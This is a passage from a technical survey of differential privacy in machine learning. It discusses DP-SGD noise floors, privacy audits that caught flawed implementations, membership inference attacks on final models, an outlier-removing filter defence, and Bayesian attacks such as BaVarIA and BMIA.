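| Linear model, σ = 5.04 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Linear model, σ = 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.637 | 0.613 |

The attacks on ResNet-18 were barely better than guessing, because ordinary variation between training runs moved the score 62 times as much as adding the record did. The linear model was built to be easy to attack. The target's gradient is the same at every step, and no other record's gradient interferes with it. The attack on that model came close to the limit, so the limit is realistic for some models even though the attacks on ResNet-18 stayed well below it.

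The exact noise level for a target accuracy of 0.55 also gives ε between 0.94 and 1.02 at δ = 0.00001, which caps the true positive rate at about 0.28% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### What a favourable guarantee costs

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, posted in January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved how little noise is too little. Their result concerns one epoch of shuffled training, in which each record appears in exactly one of M batches. Either

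σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M),

or some attacker has an advantage of at least about

1/2 × (1 − 1 / √(4π ln M)).

The proof uses a simple attack that computes one score per batch, as in the one-step test, and flags the record as a member if the highest score passes a threshold. Without the record, all M scores are pure noise, and their maximum averages at most √(2 ln M). With the record, one score rises by 1/σ. If σ is below the floor, that rise is larger than the usual maximum of the noise. For M = 390, the floor is σ = 0.29, and below it the attacker can catch at least half of the members while wrongly flagging at most 11.5% of non-members.

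The floor falls very slowly as the dataset grows, because it depends on the logarithm of M. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for 1.3 million images and about 0.17 for 5.8 billion. Under Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently, the floor is the same, but the guaranteed advantage below it is about 37% smaller.

Training at the noise floor already reduced accuracy substantially. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs with batches of 128 reached 80.1% accuracy without clipping or noise, and 40.4% with clipping and σ = 0.29. With batches of 512, accuracy fell less, from 70.5% to 59.8% at σ = 0.33. Ertan and van Dijk kept the optimiser settings that worked best without noise, so tuning for private training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

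Meeting the floor is also far from enough for a good guarantee. With batches of 128 and σ = 0.29, ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 103.7 after ten. The October calibration, which aims to limit attacks to 55% accuracy, uses a σ about five times the floor for its M of 100. These results assume that the attacker sees every noisy step and can subtract the other records' gradients. An attacker who sees only the finished model has less information.

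### When the limit holds

A stated ε limits attacks only if it describes the training that actually took place.

The usual calculation of ε assumes Poisson sampling, which picks records independently for each batch. But independent picking is slow on large datasets, so most training code shuffles the data and goes through it once per epoch. Developers often still report the Poisson ε. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audited shuffled training and found leakage of up to four times the claimed ε. If a developer claimed ε = 1 and the true value were 4, the cap on the TPR at a 0.1% FPR would rise from 0.27% to 5.5%. Random allocation keeps the single pass per epoch, and the October formula provides a correct calculation for it.

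The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. The limit of C on one record's influence applies when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. If they differ by replacing one record with another, the sum of clipped gradients can move by 2C, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. The developer then needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. With Gaussian noise and full batches, a run with ε = 4 under the add-or-remove definition has an ε of about 9 under the replacement definition. Published values of ε are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

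A record-level guarantee is weaker for someone with several records, like some of the patients in Knolle and colleagues' audit. If a person contributes four records, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 4 for the person, and δ can also increase.

### How an attack exposed a faulty implementation

The code must also add the noise that the proof assumes. An auditor can test this by turning the inequality around:

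ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack gives a lower bound on ε above the claimed value, the claim is false.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, did this to Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips signals inside the network. Its published code trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The audit had four steps:

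1. Take a test image of a digit, give it the wrong label and draw a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They tried 25 images and kept the one that leaked most.
2. Use 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold, then discard those models so that the choice could not bias the result.
3. Train 100,000 new models with the image and 100,000 without it.
4. Flag the image as a member whenever a model's loss on it falls below the threshold.

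The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others. At an FPR of 0.174%, the TPR should be at most about 0.22% under the claimed guarantee, but the attack reached 4.9%. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79. They needed so many models only to get a high estimate of ε. To reject the claimed value with 99% confidence, 1,000 would have been enough.

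The noise was 4,096 times too small because the code divided by the batch size twice. It averaged the loss over the batch, which shrank each record's signal by that factor before clipping, and then divided the assumed influence of one record by the batch size again. The system's developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. The correct amount of noise made the model much less accurate.

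An attack of this kind can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, since another record might leak more. It also doesn't locate the mistake. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a less demanding check for developers who can run the code. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records every output of its noise-adding functions, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset with the recorded outputs substituted for the new ones. Any other part of the program that behaves differently must be using private data without protection. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding function across the two runs, to detect whether changing the dataset affects them more than the code declares.

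In a simple example, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares that one person can change it by only 1. Two runs whose data differ by one person give counts that differ by 2, and the tool reports the error. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which developers use for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations. They stopped checking each implementation at its first bug, so there may be more bugs.

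## What can an attacker recover when only the final model is released?

The limits worked out so far assume that the attacker sees every noisy step. Most developers release only the finished model, or only its predictions, which gives the attacker much less information. This matters most to developers who train with an ε of 8 or 10 to keep their models accurate. Their guarantee rules out very little, so they are relying on the finished model to reveal less than the guarantee allows.

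### Why the final model reveals less

An attacker who sees only the final model can't test each training step separately, because the final parameters are the starting parameters plus the sum of all the updates. That sum includes the noise from every step, including steps that didn't use the target record. The attacker can't subtract the other records' gradients, because those depend on intermediate parameters that the developer never released. When the target record changes the parameters, the other records' later gradients also change, and they often partly reverse the target's effect.

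The table uses an invented example to show how much each effect matters. Training lasts 50 steps with σ = 1, and the target's clipped gradient always has length C and points in the same direction. The attacker knows everything except the noise and whether the target was in the training set. The table gives the separation μ between members and non-members, where a μ of 1 corresponds to a TPR of 9.2% at a 1% FPR.

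| Target takes part in | Attacker sees every step | Final model only, nothing pulls back | Final model only, each step undoes 10% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first step | 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| All 50 steps | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

A target that takes part only in the first step shifts the final total by one unit, while 50 steps of noise have a combined standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If each later step also undoes a tenth of the shift, the shift almost disappears. But if the target takes part in every step and no step undoes any of the shift, the total shifts by 50 units and the separation is the same as with per-step access, so hiding the intermediate models doesn't help.

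For convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, researchers have proved that a record used early in training becomes harder to detect as training continues, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so the proof does not apply, and later steps may preserve or even enlarge the change that the record made to the model.

### What very small amounts of noise do

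Early evidence suggested that the final model was safe. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA against small convolutional networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Clipping alone weakened the attack, and at the larger clipping norms, adding very little noise reduced it to chance. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Noise multiplier σ | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
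| 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

At C = 5, noise with σ = 0.2 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The formal guarantee at that noise level is almost useless, since a single step that includes the record has an ε of about 33 at δ = 0.00001. The attack may have failed because LiRA depends on the model fitting its members very closely, which the noise prevents. The test used ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, most of which LiRA can't identify even without a defence, so it gives little evidence about the most exposed records.

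Mitchell and colleagues tested more exposed records in June 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on emails from the energy company Enron. They inserted 3,000 canaries once each and kept 3,000 similar ones out. They clipped gradients to length 1 and set σ to either 0 or 1/256. The membership score was the rise in a canary's log-probability during fine-tuning:

score = log Pr(canary | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(canary | original model).

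With σ = 1/256, each step that includes a canary can add a separation of 256. Over 2,700 steps, the formal μ is about 13,000 if the canary is in every batch and about 572 if, more realistically, it is in five. An attack with a μ of 7 already makes almost no mistakes, so neither value places a useful limit on an attack's accuracy.

Even so, the noise greatly reduced what the attack could detect. Without noise, the model took about 1,300 steps to predict fresh emails as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model. When Mitchell and colleagues trained for the same number of steps with noise, the measured μ fell below 1.35 for every kind of canary except some written by a language model. They consider leakage worrying at a μ of 1.35, which corresponds to catching 75% of members at a 25% FPR, or about 16% at a 1% FPR.

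The noisy model needed about 2,700 steps to match the ordinary one on fresh emails. After that longer run, again only the canaries written by a language model were above 1.35. An auditor who had used random tokens, real emails or templates filled with fake personal details would have concluded that the noise was enough. Small noise removes much of the signal in the final model, but the 2021 finding that attacks do no better than chance doesn't hold for every record.

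### Attacks designed for the final model

Auditors have recovered more of the signal by controlling parts of the process that earlier final-model attacks left alone. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the starting parameters. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting point, so the auditor may pick the worst one. Their procedure was:

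1. Train a model without privacy on data similar to the private data, until ordinary records produce very small gradients. For CIFAR-10, they pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on half of CIFAR-10.
2. Use that model as the fixed starting point for 200 DP-SGD runs on the other half, 100 with the target record and 100 without.
3. Measure each final model's loss on the target, and convert the attack's error rates into an empirical epsilon.

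The model has little left to learn from the other records, so they barely change it, and its training updates consist mostly of the target's contribution plus noise. This is close to the favourable case in the invented example. An attacker could create these conditions in practice by publishing a pre-trained model that others then fine-tune on private data.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, left the starting parameters alone and changed the query. Auditors usually insert a canary and then measure the model's loss on that same canary. But differential privacy limits everything the model reveals, so the auditor may query any input that shows whether the canary was present. Yoon and colleagues trained 512 models with a blank image in the training data and 512 without. They then adjusted the pixels of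 a query image to separate the two groups as widely as possible. One version maximised

(difference between the groups' average losses)² / (sum of their variances).

They tested the finished query on models they had not used to design it. The table compares both designs with ordinary audits at a proven ε of 10.

| Design | Data | Ordinary final-model audit | Redesigned audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted starting parameters | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.41 | 6.48 |
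| Crafted starting parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| Crafted starting parameters, training only the last layer | CIFAR-10 | 7.69 | 8.30 |
| Optimised query image | MNIST | 4.39 | 4.91 |

The crafted start raised the estimated ε much more than the optimised query did, especially on CIFAR-10. With it, the estimate reached 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 for models trained on only 1,000 records. Annamalai and De Cristofaro found that larger datasets and larger clipping norms weakened the audit, which they attribute to the extra noise. At a proven ε of 1, the optimised query raised the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.23, far less than the variation between repeated audits. It worked better when the auditor had more models to design it with.

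Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, gave the auditor more power. The auditor chooses a sequence of gradients before training and inserts them into the run without seeing any intermediate model. Each gradient puts its full allowed length C into one parameter. When the auditor inserted a gradient at every step, the empirical epsilon from the final model matched the proven one. This agrees with the second row of the invented example, since the inserted gradients add up and the other records' gradients barely affect that parameter. In small models the auditor had to choose the parameter carefully, while in very large ones almost any parameter worked. The earlier gradient audits by Nasr and colleagues required access to every update.

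If the auditor inserted the gradient only at some steps, the audit was still tighter than earlier ones but fell short of the proven ε. Cebere and colleagues then also let the auditor design the loss function, which can push the parameters further in whichever direction the inserted gradient moved them, so that training on the other records preserves the signal. This closed the gap when batches were large relative to the noise, but not when they were smaller. The remaining gap suggests that hiding the intermediate models does protect records in neural networks, though less than in convex problems.

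These audits probably overstate what they have proved. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) examine two common shortcuts. Auditors often choose the best threshold using the same models that they score, which favours lucky results. They also convert error rates into ε with the Gaussian method, which is exact for a full-batch run whose every step is visible but can fail when steps are hidden. For example, if a hidden first step decides at random whether the second step uses the record, the final output for a member is a mixture of two Gaussians, and no single pair of Gaussians gives the same error rates. In Modi and colleagues' experiments, choosing the threshold on separate models often made estimates for DP-SGD three to ten times smaller.

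### A filter that removes unusual records

Modi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, propose lowering the empirical epsilon without giving up the proven one. Their defence adds a filter to DP-SGD:

1. Each time a record enters a batch, compute a score from that record and the current model. In the main experiments, the score is the largest absolute entry in the record's gradient.
2. At the end of each epoch, drop the highest-scoring records in each class. On the image datasets they dropped five per class.
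3. Set the gradients of dropped records to zero for the rest of training.

Over 100 epochs this removes 5,000 images, which is 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

Removing records according to their data would normally weaken a privacy guarantee. The filter avoids this because a record's score depends on the other records only through the model, which already contains noise. For example, one dataset might contain records with scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and a second might contain the same records plus a canary with score 8. If the filter drops the top two from each, the first dataset keeps 4 and 2, and the second keeps 7, 4 and 2, so they still differ by one record. Modi and colleagues prove that this always holds when the same model scores both datasets. The usual privacy calculation therefore still holds for the next step and for the total over all steps. The argument would fail for a score based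 on the average gradient of the batch, because one record could then change every other record's score.

In the example, the canary still affects training after the filter has dropped it, because its presence kept the record with score 7 from being dropped. The proof therefore can't establish a smaller ε than ordinary DP-SGD's, and any improvement has to be demonstrated in experiments.

For each audit, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, from the same random starting parameters, and compared the final models' losses on the canary. With a blank image as the canary, a convolutional network on MNIST and a proven ε of 10, the empirical ε was 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it. Repeating this with 1,000 models gave 4.01 and 0.09. With the filter, the empirical ε was close to zero at almost every proven ε from 2 to 10, both on MNIST and for a wide residual network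 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in 24 of 25 settings. For the other, a network trained on shopping records at ε = 10, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

The table gives their results at a proven ε of 10 for harder canaries, using the convolutional networks.

| Canary | Data | Empirical ε without filter | Empirical ε with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
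| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

They also ran Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack on mislabelled pictures, this time without DP-SGD. Against HAMP, which hides evidence of memorisation by scrambling the model's confidences, the attack reached a TPR of 28.5% at a 0.1% FPR. Against the filter alone, which removes the pictures before the model memorises them, it reached 0.95%.

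The invented example suggests why the filter works so well against an attacker who sees only the final model. A canary normally takes part throughout training, so its contributions accumulate. The filter usually drops an obvious outlier within the first few epochs, and the remaining epochs then obscure the canary's early contributions. An attacker who saw every step would still see those contributions in full.

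### Attacks on the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence by designing a canary that the filter would not drop. They took a picture from class 1, gave it the label 0 and adjusted its pixels to reduce

loss of the starting model on the canary + λ × max(0, s − τ).

Here s is the canary's score in the epoch when the filter drops it, τ is the lowest score the filter dropped in that epoch, and λ is the weight given to escaping the filter. They made 50 rounds of adjustments, training three models in each round to see when the filter acted.

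With λ = 0, the filter dropped the canary after about six epochs on average. Positive values of λ delayed this to between 13 and 17 epochs, but no setting kept the canary in for all 100. The canary that lasted longest was also a worse canary than the original image. Its empirical epsilon was 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it, compared with 2.45 and 0.65 for the original.

This is only weak evidence that the filter resists adaptive attacks. A good canary has high loss on models that haven't trained on it and low loss on models that have. Both parts of the objective favour a canary that already has low loss or produces small gradients, and neither rewards a difference between the two groups of models. Modi and colleagues used the starting model's loss because measuring that difference directly would have meant differentiating through all of training. Metagradient canaries do this for ordinary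 training, though it takes a lot of computation, so someone could attempt a stronger test.

They also tested auditors who can insert gradients. One attack added 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to stay below the filter's cut-off throughout training. The empirical epsilon was 27.26 both with and without the filter. This is the highest value the Gaussian formula can give with 200 models on each side, so the attack made no mistakes.

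A second attack exploited the filter. The auditor inserted 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, which sum to zero. The filter dropped the first group, so nothing cancelled out the second, and the empirical epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues describe the undefended leakage as near zero, which doesn't fit the 4.43 they list, but the increase is large either way.

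These figures measure the leakage of hundreds of inserted gradients together, so they don't contradict a proven ε of 10 for one record. The second attack also depends on knowing the filter's settings. When Modi and colleagues used groups of only 10 and 5, the filter removed both groups and the leakage was zero. They could not reproduce the effect with real training records, because they couldn't control the norm of each record's gradient from one epoch to the next. The attacks that worked relied on inserted gradients, so a developer who computes all the gradients and releases only the final model blocks them.

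### Real privacy or weak audits?

Modi and colleagues say their low figures could mean either that the filtered models leak less than the theory allows or that current audits cannot detect what they leak.

The evidence for a real effect is good for one kind of record, the obvious outlier. On MNIST, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models remained in a test with 1,000 models and a threshold chosen on a separate half of them. The mechanism is also easy to understand, since the filter drops the most exposed records. Dropping them could leave other records exposed in their place, but no ordinary MNIST record leaked more after filtering than the canary had before it. That is a lenient comparison, because the canary was the most exposed record in the experiment.

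The results for CIFAR-10 are much less certain. Audits of the convolutional network with a blank canary and the filter running every epoch gave estimates of 0, 0.36 and 0.43 in three experiments that seem to share settings. One audit without the filter gave 0.46. Choosing thresholds on separate models gave an estimate of zero for that network at a proven ε of 10, even without the filter. Because this audit detected no leakage from ordinary DP-SGD, it can't show that the filter reduced leakage.

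The choice of canaries is a more general problem. Blank images, mislabelled pictures and ClipBKD records are all outliers by design, and the filter is meant to remove outliers. A record whose score stays just below the cut-off would remain for the whole run, and the experiment with 500 gradients shows that such contributions can leak when there are enough of them. Nobody has shown how much one such record leaks through the final model. The audits also started from ordinary random parameters rather than Annamalai and De Cristofaro's crafted ones. The effect of a crafted start is unclear, because it makes the canary stand out more to both the attacker and the filter.

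The filter was also less effective against groups. When Modi and colleagues inserted 500 mislabelled pictures at once, the filter dropped about 75% of them, and the empirical epsilon for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. This is relevant to people who contribute many unusual records, such as hospital patients with long histories.

Unusual records can also be those a developer most needs to keep. Modi and colleagues tested the filter on a version of MNIST in which each class had a majority colour and a minority colour. When 99.5% of each class had the majority colour, the filter removed every minority image and only about 1% of the others. When 75% did, it removed 3% to 4% of minority images and about 1% of the others. In an audit of the 75% version without the filter, the empirical epsilon was 1.15 for a minority canary and 0.04 for a majority canary.

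## Do statistical priors and Bayesian estimates help when noise blurs the score?

DP-SGD makes a record's membership score vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to the record, so an attacker with only a few shadow models struggles to interpret a given score. A statistical prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the target model, can supply some of the missing information. It can bring a poorly informed attack closer to the limits set by differential privacy, but not past them.

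Researchers in this field use "prior" for three things. A base rate is the share of candidate records that are members. A data prior describes what records look like, for example that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A score prior describes the likely mean and variance of a record's score before the attacker measures them with shadow models.

### Base rates and precision

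The membership game uses a fair coin, so its base rate is 50%. Suppose an attack on a noisy model has a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 1%, and that only 10% of 10,000 candidates are members. The attack flags 20 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so only 18% of the flagged records are members. If half the candidates were members, the figure would be 67%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

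odds that a flagged record is a member = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p),

where p is the base rate. Here that is 2 × 1/9, or 2 to 9. To be right about 95% of flagged records at this base rate, an attack needs a TPR 171 times its FPR. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε when δ is negligible, so no attack can reach 95% precision if ε is below about 5.1.

However, the base rate depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows that a patient attended the clinic that supplied the data might start from 60%, and the same weak attack would then raise the probability to 75%. Most of that certainty comes from the attacker's prior knowledge rather than from the model.

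Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, show exactly where the base rate enters an attack. They study graph neural networks, which learn from linked records such as the users of a social network. For unlinked records, their result reduces to

log odds of membership = log c − log c̄ + log(p / (1 − p)),

where c is the target model's confidence in the correct class and c̄ is the average confidence of comparable models. The formula treats training as a random draw that favours parameters with a low total loss. Adding a record to the training set then makes a model more probable in proportion to its confidence on that record.

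If the attacker uses the same base rate for every record, the last term is a constant. It shifts the threshold but doesn't change how records are ranked, so the AUC and the TPR at a fixed FPR stay the same. Base rates that differ between records change the ranking. Raising a record's base rate from 10% to 60% multiplies its odds of membership by 13.5, while the attack in the example multiplies them by 2.

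### RMIA, BASE and how much to estimate

The first two terms of that formula make up a membership score that Lassila and colleagues call BASE. With K shadow models, it is

BASE = log c − log((c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K).

If the target model gives the correct class 90% confidence and the shadow models average 60%, the score is log 1.5. The attacker doesn't need to know how the score is distributed for members and non-members separately.

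RMIA, which Knolle and colleagues used on chest radiographs, makes a similar comparison less directly, by counting how often the target record's rise in confidence is at least γ times that of many random records from the population. Lassila and colleagues proved that BASE and RMIA rank records identically when γ = 1 and the shadow models include the target record in the usual way. BASE needs far fewer queries because it skips the random records.

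Brännvall orders the two attacks and LiRA by how many quantities the attacker estimates for each record. The table gives the TPR at a 1% FPR for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy.

| Score | What the attacker estimates for each record | 8 shadow models | 254 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE1 (same ranking as RMIA) | One average over all shadow models | 9.8% | 11.3% |
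| BASE2 | Separate "in" and "out" averages | 8.6% | 13.2% |
| BASE3 | Two averages and one shared variance | 7.2% | 14.2% |
| BASE4 (LiRA's formula) | Two averages and two variances | 2.7% | 14.3% |

With 8 shadow models, each "in" or "out" variance comes from about four values, and it can be far too small if a few of them happen to be close together. With 254 models the estimates are reliable, and the extra detail helps. Brännvall compared simple and detailed scores on 12 combinations of dataset and architecture. At low FPRs, simple scores did better with 8 models and detailed scores did better with 254 in all 12. Detailed scores overtook simple ones at roughly 32 to 64 models.

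LiRA reached 9.2% with 8 shadow models when it used the pooled variance that its released code applies when there are few models. Below 64 models, the attacker ignores the shadow models' evidence of how much an individual record's score varies, and from 64 upwards relies on it entirely, with no gradual transition.

### BaVarIA, a prior over the score

BaVarIA, which Brännvall proposed in March 2026, replaces this switch with a gradual one. It treats the "in" scores and the "out" scores of each record as two Gaussians with unknown means and variances, and gives each pair of unknowns a normal-inverse-gamma prior. This prior has four settings:

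- m₀ is the expected mean. Brännvall sets it to the average score over all records in the same class, "in" or "out".
- κ₀ is the weight of that expectation, counted in observations. The default is 1.
- α₀ is the weight of the prior on the variance. The default is 2.
- β₀ sets the size of the expected variance, which is β₀ / (α₀ − 1). By default it equals the variance of all scores in the class.

Formally, the variance s² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀, and given s², the mean follows a Gaussian centred on m₀ with variance s²/κ₀. The attacker then trains shadow models. If n of them give scores with average φ̄, and Q is the sum of the squared distances from that average, the settings become

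m′ = (κ₀ m₀ + n φ̄) / (κ₀ + n)

κ′ = κ₀ + n

α′ = α₀ + n/2

β′ = β₀ + Q/2 + κ₀ n (φ̄ − m₀)² / (2(κ₀ + n)).

The last term of β′ raises the variance when the record's average lies far from the class average. There are two ways to use the result:

- BaVarIA-n keeps the ordinary averages, takes β′/(α′ − 1) as each variance and puts them into LiRA's formula.
- BaVarIA-t replaces each Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. It has 2α′ degrees of freedom, centre m′ and squared scale β′(κ′ + 1) / (α′κ′). The score is the logarithm of the "in" density divided by the "out" density.

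An invented example shows the effect. Suppose "out" scores average 2 over all records, with a variance of 1. Four shadow models trained without record x give it scores of 2.6, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.4. Their average is 3, Q is 0.32, and the sample variance is only 0.08. The update gives

β′ = 1 + 0.16 + (1 × 4 × 1) / (2 × 5) = 1.56 and α′ = 2 + 2 = 4,

so BaVarIA-n uses a variance of 1.56 / 3 = 0.52, about halfway between the sample's 0.08 and the global value of 1.

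Suppose the target model gives x a score of 4. If the variance is 0.08, a non-member would score this high about once in 5,000 runs, so the attacker would almost certainly flag x. If it is 0.52, a non-member would do so about once in 12 runs, so the score is weak evidence of membership. The next table shows the same update with more shadow models and the same average and sample variance.

| "Out" shadow models | Sample variance | BaVarIA-n variance | BaVarIA-t degrees of freedom |
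|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 8 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 36 |
| 127 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 131 |

As n grows, the prior loses its influence and both versions turn into LiRA.

The prior is most useful when the attacker has no shadow model trained on the target record. In that case, LiRA's offline variant discards the "in" side of the comparison. BaVarIA can still use the "in" side by relying on the prior alone, since there are no "in" scores to update it. The attacker estimates that prior from other records, whose membership in the shadow models' training sets is known.

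### Results without noise

Brännvall averaged the TPR at a 1% FPR over the 12 combinations, with 64 shadow models and no differential privacy:

| Shadow models | LiRA | BaVarIA-n | BaVarIA-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half trained on the target record | 26.6% | 27.2% | 27.1% |
| None trained on the target record | 21.6% | 24.6% | 24.2% |

BaVarIA-n beat LiRA on all 12 combinations in the top row, but always by less than one percentage point. In the bottom row it won on ten, by up to 8.3 points. It lost on both CIFAR-10 models, where its TPR was 7.4% against LiRA's 8.7% on one and 3.2% against 3.8% on the other. The improvement in the top row was largest, at 1.8 points, with 32 shadow models, where LiRA still uses a single variance for every record, and it shrinks towards zero with more models.

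With only 8 shadow models, LiRA had the best TPR at a 1% FPR on 7 of the 12 combinations, always by a small margin. BaVarIA-t had the best AUC on 11, but its heavy tails make extreme scores less conclusive for both members and non-members, so it detects fewer members at low FPRs. Brännvall therefore recommends BaVarIA-n for audits that look at low FPRs.

LiRA and BaVarIA-n assume Gaussian scores, but this assumption sometimes fails. For one CIFAR-100 network, a standard normality test rejected it for the "in" scores of 74% of records. The Gaussian attacks still beat the alternatives, perhaps because a target model's score usually falls near the middle of the distribution, where the Gaussian approximation is good.

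### What happens when the developer adds noise

Brännvall then retrained the target and shadow models with DP-SGD on four datasets, using a clipping norm of 10 and 64 shadow models, so the attacks were adapted to the defence. The table gives the results at a noise multiplier of 1. The last three columns are TPRs at a 1% FPR, where blind guessing gives 1.0%.

| Data | ε | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, σ = 1 | LiRA | BaVarIA-n | RMIA/BASE |
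|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7 | 76.1% | 54.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.1 | 40.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Location records | 8.9 | 66.4% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Shopping records | 5.7 | 89.6% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Every attack performs close to guessing, and the score that requires the least estimation does best on all four datasets. If 10% of records were members, even a record flagged by RMIA on CIFAR-10 would have only about a 13% chance of being a member.

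The reason is that noise shrinks the difference between a record's "in" and "out" averages until the attacker can no longer measure it. Suppose the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations. With 64 shadow models, each average comes from about 32 scores, so the estimated difference has a standard error of

√(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25 standard deviations.

The estimate then has the wrong sign for about 34% of records. For those records, LiRA treats high confidence as evidence against membership. RMIA and BASE don't estimate the difference. They assume that unusually high confidence points to membership by the same amount for every record. This assumption is crude but has the right sign.

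In this example, an attacker who knew the difference would have an AUC of 0.528 and a TPR of 1.3% at a 1% FPR. One who estimated it from 64 shadow models would have an AUC of about 0.51, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 1,600 shadow models. Brännvall's measurements at σ = 1 are similar, with AUCs of 0.522 to 0.535 for RMIA and 0.505 to 0.511 for LiRA.

BaVarIA doesn't solve this problem, because it was built to stabilise the variance and most of the error is now in the means. BaVarIA-n uses the ordinary means. BaVarIA-t pulls them towards the means of the whole class, but gives those the weight of only one observation against 32. A prior on the difference between the two means might work better. If it were strong enough, every record would get the same small positive difference, and the score would behave much like BASE.

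RMIA overtook the Gaussian attacks as the noise grew. By AUC, it beat all of them on one of the four datasets in the baseline, two at σ = 0.01, three at σ = 0.1 and all four at σ = 1. BaVarIA-n matched or narrowly beat LiRA at every noise level. Even the smallest amount of noise, σ = 0.01, removed much of the signal. On CIFAR-10, it cut the best attack's TPR from 15.6% to 4.9% and accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, with ε above one million.

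These tests are weaker evidence about useful private models than the ε values suggest. The CIFAR-100 and location models are too inaccurate at σ = 1 to deploy, and only the shopping model has good accuracy. The large clipping norm of 10 may also have weakened the attacks, as it did in Pradhan and colleagues' audits with real pictures. A smaller norm might therefore produce a more accurate model that leaks more.

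### Sampling one model's weights

Another Bayesian method estimates the spread of a record's score without training many shadow models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, train a single reference model and ask which other weights would have fitted its data almost as well. Their attack, BMIA, works as follows:

1. Train one reference model on data that doesn't include the target record.
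2. Approximate the distribution of plausible weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. This is the Laplace approximation. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly raises the loss, and narrow elsewhere. They apply it only to the last layer.
3. Draw M sets of weights from this Gaussian and compute the target record's score under each.
4. Compare the target model's score s₀ with the average s̄ and standard deviation ŝ of those scores:

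t = (s₀ − s̄) / (ŝ √(1 + 1/M)).

5. Flag the record if t is too large for a Student-t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

On CIFAR-100, BMIA had a TPR of 35.75% at a 1% FPR. LiRA with eight reference models had 23.20% and took eight times as long to train. On shopping records, both reached 4.6%. BMIA's advantage narrows as attackers get more resources. With 64 reference models each on CIFAR-100, BMIA reached 45.57% and LiRA 43.33%.

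Liu and colleagues split the variance of a score into two parts, one from uncertainty about the weights given a training set and one from the choice of training set. Resampling the weights of a single reference model estimates only the first. The version of their method that uses several reference models also estimates the second.

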